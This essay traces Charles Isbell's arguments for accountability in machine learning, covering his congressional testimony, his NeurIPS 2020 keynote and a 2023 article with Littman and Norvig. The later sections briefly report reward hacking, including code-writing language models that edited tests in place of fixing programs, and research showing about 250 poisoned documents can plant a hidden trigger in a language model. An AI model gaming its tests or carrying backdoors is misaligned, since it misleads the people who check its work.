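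## How Isbell and Littman came to speak on accountability

When Isbell was a doctoral student at MIT in the 1990s, a friend told him that he was breaking all of their face recognition software. The researchers had been taking pictures of people with much lighter skin, and the software failed on his face. Isbell told the story to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 14 February 2018, according to *Game Changers* (2018), the House Oversight Committee's printed record of the hearing. He said the researchers found "ways around the problem of me", published their papers and then wrote better algorithms that did not depend on the same assumptions.

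Isbell was recalling events from two decades earlier and named neither the software nor the papers, so it is hard to know how badly the software failed or how fully it was fixed. Still, the researchers seem to have noticed the fault only because someone with darker skin worked near them. Quartz, reporting on the hearing the same day, mentioned MIT Media Lab research that found face recognition was still significantly worse for people of colour.

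### What he asked for in 2018

The story was part of an answer to Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, who had asked what biases the witnesses had seen because of the field's lack of diversity. Ian Buck of the chip maker Nvidia replied that AI as a technique has no bias and that bias comes from the data. Isbell agreed about the data but said the first problem is that people want to believe technology is neutral, no more biased than a hammer or a screwdriver. Even those tools, he said, only work in certain ways and in certain circumstances. Someone who thinks a tool is neutral has little reason to look hard at the data, so bias there can go unnoticed. Isbell proposed training people from the beginning to question where their data come from and what they are assuming.

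In his opening statement he had asked for three things:

- People should be able to inspect the algorithm.
- The kind of data used to build it should be available. It helps to know, for example, that a medical system learned to detect heart attacks mostly in men.
- The system should come with reasons for its decisions. "This applicant was assigned higher risk because" is more useful than the bare score, and harder to abuse.

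He also wanted the public to be "compurate", his word for understanding computing the way a literate person understands writing.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought it would be a mistake to require transparency by law. He asked the members whether they would want their child diagnosed by a highly transparent system that is 80% accurate or a less transparent one that is 99% accurate.

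That is a difficulty for anyone who insists on explanations, but it has little bearing on the request for information about the data. A hospital can disclose whose records went into a system without making the system less accurate. It also needs to know this before it can trust the 99%. If the developers trained and tested the system mostly on men, the figure is weak evidence of how well it will work for a woman.

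Etzioni also asked what people were comparing these systems with. He said human decision-makers are often racist or sexist, and cited research suggesting that judges rule worse when they are hungry (a finding other researchers dispute). He argued that a system should be better than what exists now, and that anyone who insists on a bias-free one will fail. This seems like the right test for whether to use a system, but it helps less in deciding how closely to watch one, because a biased program can repeat the same error in every court that buys it, not just in one judge's courtroom. Isbell made a similar point to Congress in 2022, when he said AI amplifies people's ability to make decisions, "including bad ones".

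By then he had also become more explicit about the difficulties of transparency. In his written statement for the 2022 hearing, Isbell acknowledged that modern algorithms are too complex for people to inspect by hand, and that a more transparent system is easier to hack and easier for competitors to copy. He considered these technical problems that called for new tools, not reasons to give up.

### The forecasts

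In 2018, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked at the same MIT laboratory in the 1990s, asked the four witnesses when a program would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that people can't tell it from a human. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel said twenty years or more. Buck said decades, and compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Isbell guessed "the day after I die, because that's how these things usually work". Etzioni expected it much sooner, because he thought the test mostly measured human gullibility, but he put true human-level intelligence at least 20 to 25 years away.

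Etzioni was right about the test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had people chat with a human and a program at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time.

He was much too cautious about when a system would be able to handle many tasks without people retraining it for each one. Asked what the next great milestone should be, he chose such a system and said the field was very far from it. Less than three years later, OpenAI won a best-paper award for GPT-3. Kahn (2020), in *A.I. needs to get real*, reported that GPT-3 could answer questions and translate with few or no examples. Khosrowshahi guaranteed that something other than neural networks would be the state of the art within five years, but neural networks still are.

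Isbell predicted that AI would soon match people on many hard individual tasks but not across the wide range of things they do every day. That distinction has blurred, since the same model can now write software, translate a contract and discuss a medical scan. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), the report on the subcommittee's hearings, called AI "an immature technology". That description was reasonable then but would be odd today.

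One of his complaints has held up better. He said developers tend to build a system, freeze it and release it as if nobody would react, and companies still mostly release language models with their learned numbers fixed. His example was a spam filter, which learns what spam looks like until the senders work out its rules and change their messages, and the contest escalates. He wanted more research on "long-lived" AI that could go on learning among people for decades, which is close to what he had tried on a small scale with Cobot.

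### The keynote

Isbell made the argument to his own field on 7 December 2020, in the opening keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The conference was online because of the pandemic and drew more than 20,000 participants. Peter Stone, one of Cobot's builders, moderated.

The talk was called *You Can't Escape Hyperparameters and Latent Variables*. A hyperparameter is a setting that the designer chooses rather than one learned in training, such as how many adjustable numbers the bank's loan formula contains. A latent variable is a factor that affects the data but is not directly observed. For example, the bank has no column for an applicant's job security, which still affects who repays.

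Both terms also describe the wider problem. Designers leave their own choices in a system, and the data reflect things that nobody recorded. Isbell gave Congress an example in 2022. Courts use programs that are supposed to predict whether someone will commit another crime, but the records only show whether police arrested the person again and a court convicted them. People from heavily policed areas are more likely to be arrested again, so the program scores them as riskier, and the scores can bring still more policing to the same areas. Quartz quoted him making the same argument in 2018.

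In the abstract of *You Can't Escape Hyperparameters and Latent Variables* (2020), Isbell compared machine learning with technologies that became widespread and then killed people. He mentioned an aircraft disaster caused by a badly designed interface and a cancer patient who received a lethal dose of radiation because of a buggy controller. The second case matches the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Isbell wrote that a field in this position has to choose whether to grow up and take responsibility for the harm its products do, and that machine learning had reached that point.

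The comparison works in that the Therac-25's faults lay partly in ordinary software and partly in how people tested and used the machine. But an overdose is easier to trace than a bad credit score, because a family knows that the patient died after treatment, while someone whom a program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved.

According to Kahn, Isbell told machine learning researchers to stop avoiding responsibility by claiming that real-world consequences belonged to data science, anthropology or political science. He said that when they write an algorithm, they should ask who will use the system, on whom, and what could go wrong, and that they should also ask people outside the field. On the TWIML AI Podcast that season, he talked about becoming more than "compiler hackers". A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, and someone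 who only improves compilers can say that other people are responsible for the programs.

Isbell presented this as a version of *A Christmas Carol* rather than a lecture. Georgia Tech's *Isbell to Present Keynote at Premier Neural Processing Conference* (2020) had announced that he would play the ghosts of AI past, present and future, but in the talk, interviews with researchers from across the field took the ghosts' place. Littman, his friend since their time at AT&T, played Scrooge as "a blinkered machine learning theorist" whom Isbell visits to discuss algorithmic bias, according to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2020 invited talks round-up* (2020). The casting gave reluctant members of the audience someone to identify with, and was probably kinder than accusing them directly. AIhub reported rave reviews.

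Willard McCarty, a humanities scholar, was also impressed. In *learning about machine learning*, McCarty (2021) picked out a contributor's remark about having "the right people in the room" when designers make important decisions, such as how to build software that advises on extending prison sentences. He thought those people should include humanities scholars. He also wished for a book that set out the argument so readers could examine it, but doubted Isbell would have time to write one.

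### Gebru and Google

A few days before the keynote, Timnit Gebru had left Google, where she co-led the AI ethics team. Google had asked her to withdraw a research paper on the ethics of large language models. She said the company fired her after she questioned its commitment to diversity in an internal message, while Google said she had resigned. More than 6,000 people, including over 2,000 Google employees, signed an open letter supporting her, and some researchers said they would stop reviewing conference papers by Google authors. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the episode had caused and promised to investigate.

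Isbell discussed the fallout on the TWIML AI Podcast, whose show notes say that Gebru was "resignated", a coinage for a dismissal that the employer calls a resignation. The dispute exposed a gap in his appeal to researchers, because an individual researcher's sense of duty has limited effect if an employer can overrule it. Gebru's job was to study the harms of such systems, and her employer could still tell her to withdraw the work.

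### The wrong people in the room

In 2021 Facebook apologised after one of its algorithms labelled Black men as primates. Atlanta Black Star's *‘The Wrong People Were In the Room’* takes its title from Isbell's explanation of the error. He also talked about PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph into a sharp one. Given a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it produced a picture of a white man. It did the same when Isbell tried it with his own photograph.

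PULSE searches through faces generated by another program until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. Many faces would match, so PULSE does not recover the original face, and its result depends on which faces the generator tends to produce. Isbell said the designers had optimised the hyperparameters "for and toward white people". The training data are at least as likely a cause, since a generator trained mostly on white faces will mostly produce white faces. Either way, someone could have caught the problem by trying the program on a few Black faces before releasing it.

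Isbell did not think that hiring alone would fix this. He said the people who join a team also need support, skills and colleagues who listen to them, and that changing a culture takes a very long time. His experience at MIT fits this. He wasn't working on the face recognition software, but the people working on it told him about the problem and then did something about it.

### Incentives and teaching

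When Isbell returned to Congress on 29 September 2022, he repeated his three requests and criticized his own profession more sharply. He wrote that engineers, lawyers and doctors had built responsibility for their actions into their fields, and that computing had not. The House Science Committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), the record of that hearing, shows him putting more weight on government than he had in 2018. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked where people should complain if someone misused their data. Isbell said that industry and universities would not naturally provide a remedy, so the legal system had to. He told another member that companies would adopt better security when the market or the law made it impossible to sell their systems without it. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce thought binding rules on AI were premature and preferred voluntary ones.

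Isbell also described a change he could make himself, which was to have computer science students take ethics earlier. For about thirty years, Georgia Tech had required them to take an ethics course, but they tended to leave it until their last term. The college made it a prerequisite for the year-long design project in the third year, so students now take it before they build anything large and before their first courses in AI or machine learning. Teachers of later courses can then expect students to answer questions about consequences.

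Haley Stevens, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the Turing test was still the right focus. Isbell said it was not, and that what mattered was the effect on real people. Brad Sherman of California was more worried about machines with general intelligence and a survival instinct. Isbell said he knew of no large research programme to prevent general intelligence, partly because "we have no idea how to get there from here". Groups at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley were already studying how to control much more capable systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the hearing.

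### The 2023 article

McCarty got something like his written version in 2023, though it was a short article and not a book. Isbell wrote it with Littman, who had earlier played the sceptic, and Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google and co-author of a standard AI textbook. They argued that people who build machine learning systems should adopt the practices software engineers had learned from fifty years of their own failures, including tracking versions, reviewing each other's code, automating tests and studying what went wrong.

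Some of their advice is meant to keep teams from fooling themselves. A team should divide its data into a training set, a validation set for choosing hyperparameters, and a test set kept apart for the final check. If the team keeps running experiments and stops when the results look good, those results may just be luck. The authors also wanted teams to record the source of all their data, partly because an attacker who supplies as little as 1% of the training data can corrupt a spam filter. More recent work suggests that an attacker may need an even smaller share. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model, even when the training set was enormous.

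They then turned to the objective function, the numerical score that a learning algorithm is set to improve. It is hard to write one that captures exactly what people want. A Roomba vacuum cleaner penalized for bumping into furniture learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumper sensors. Programs told to get the highest score in a video game wrote their names into the list of high scorers. The same problem still occurs in language models trained to write code, which have sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the program.

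A harder problem arises when people want two incompatible things. The paper's example was a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. People might require its predictions to be equally accurate for Black and white defendants, and its mistakes to harm both groups equally. These requirements can conflict. In an illustration with invented numbers, the program flags 80% of the people in each group who go on to reoffend, and 80% of its flags are right.

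| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who do not reoffend | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet someone in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get one. The reason is arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, and v the share of flags that are right, then:

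share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

With s and v both at 0.8, the first two terms multiply to 0.2 in each group. The last term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives rates of 20% and 5%. The designer could raise group B's rate to 20% by flagging 160 of its non-reoffenders, but then only half of that group's flags would be right. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags right would mean catching only 100 of its 500 reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never flags anyone wrongly.

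Human judges face the same arithmetic when they sort people into risky and safe, but they never have to write it down. Machine learning developers do, and Isbell, Littman and Norvig considered this useful because it exposes the contradiction. They said developers should settle the trade-off together with everyone affected. Isbell's warning about arrest records also applies here. If 500 people in group B committed another crime and police caught only 200 of them, the difference between the groups comes from policing.

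The section on trust comes closest to accountability in the full sense. In it, the authors wanted developers to work out what explanation a person is owed, which tests and audits would show that a system is fair, and how to correct mistakes. Their description of the technology is now more dated than their advice. They wrote that hospitals used few machine learning systems for medical images because doctors did not trust them to work on different X-ray machines. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, although authorisation doesn't show how often doctors use them or how well they work in different hospitals.

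They also wrote that engineers built each new system from scratch, and saw promise in single large models that developers could adapt to many tasks. This is now the normal way to work, and many people tell a model in words what they want instead of supplying training examples. Engineers can now put more effort into checking one large model, as the authors hoped, but any fault the checks miss may carry over to every product built on it. It is still hard to tell whether a model has learned something general or memorised an example.

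Finally, they argued for diverse teams. They reasoned that the right answer to many machine learning problems depends on who is asking, unlike the answer to 12 × 34, and that a team that relies on the majority's data will get it wrong for other people. They did not cite evidence that diverse teams release fewer faulty systems. They also called for certification to reassure users, but did not say who should issue the certificates or what should happen to a company whose certified system harms someone.
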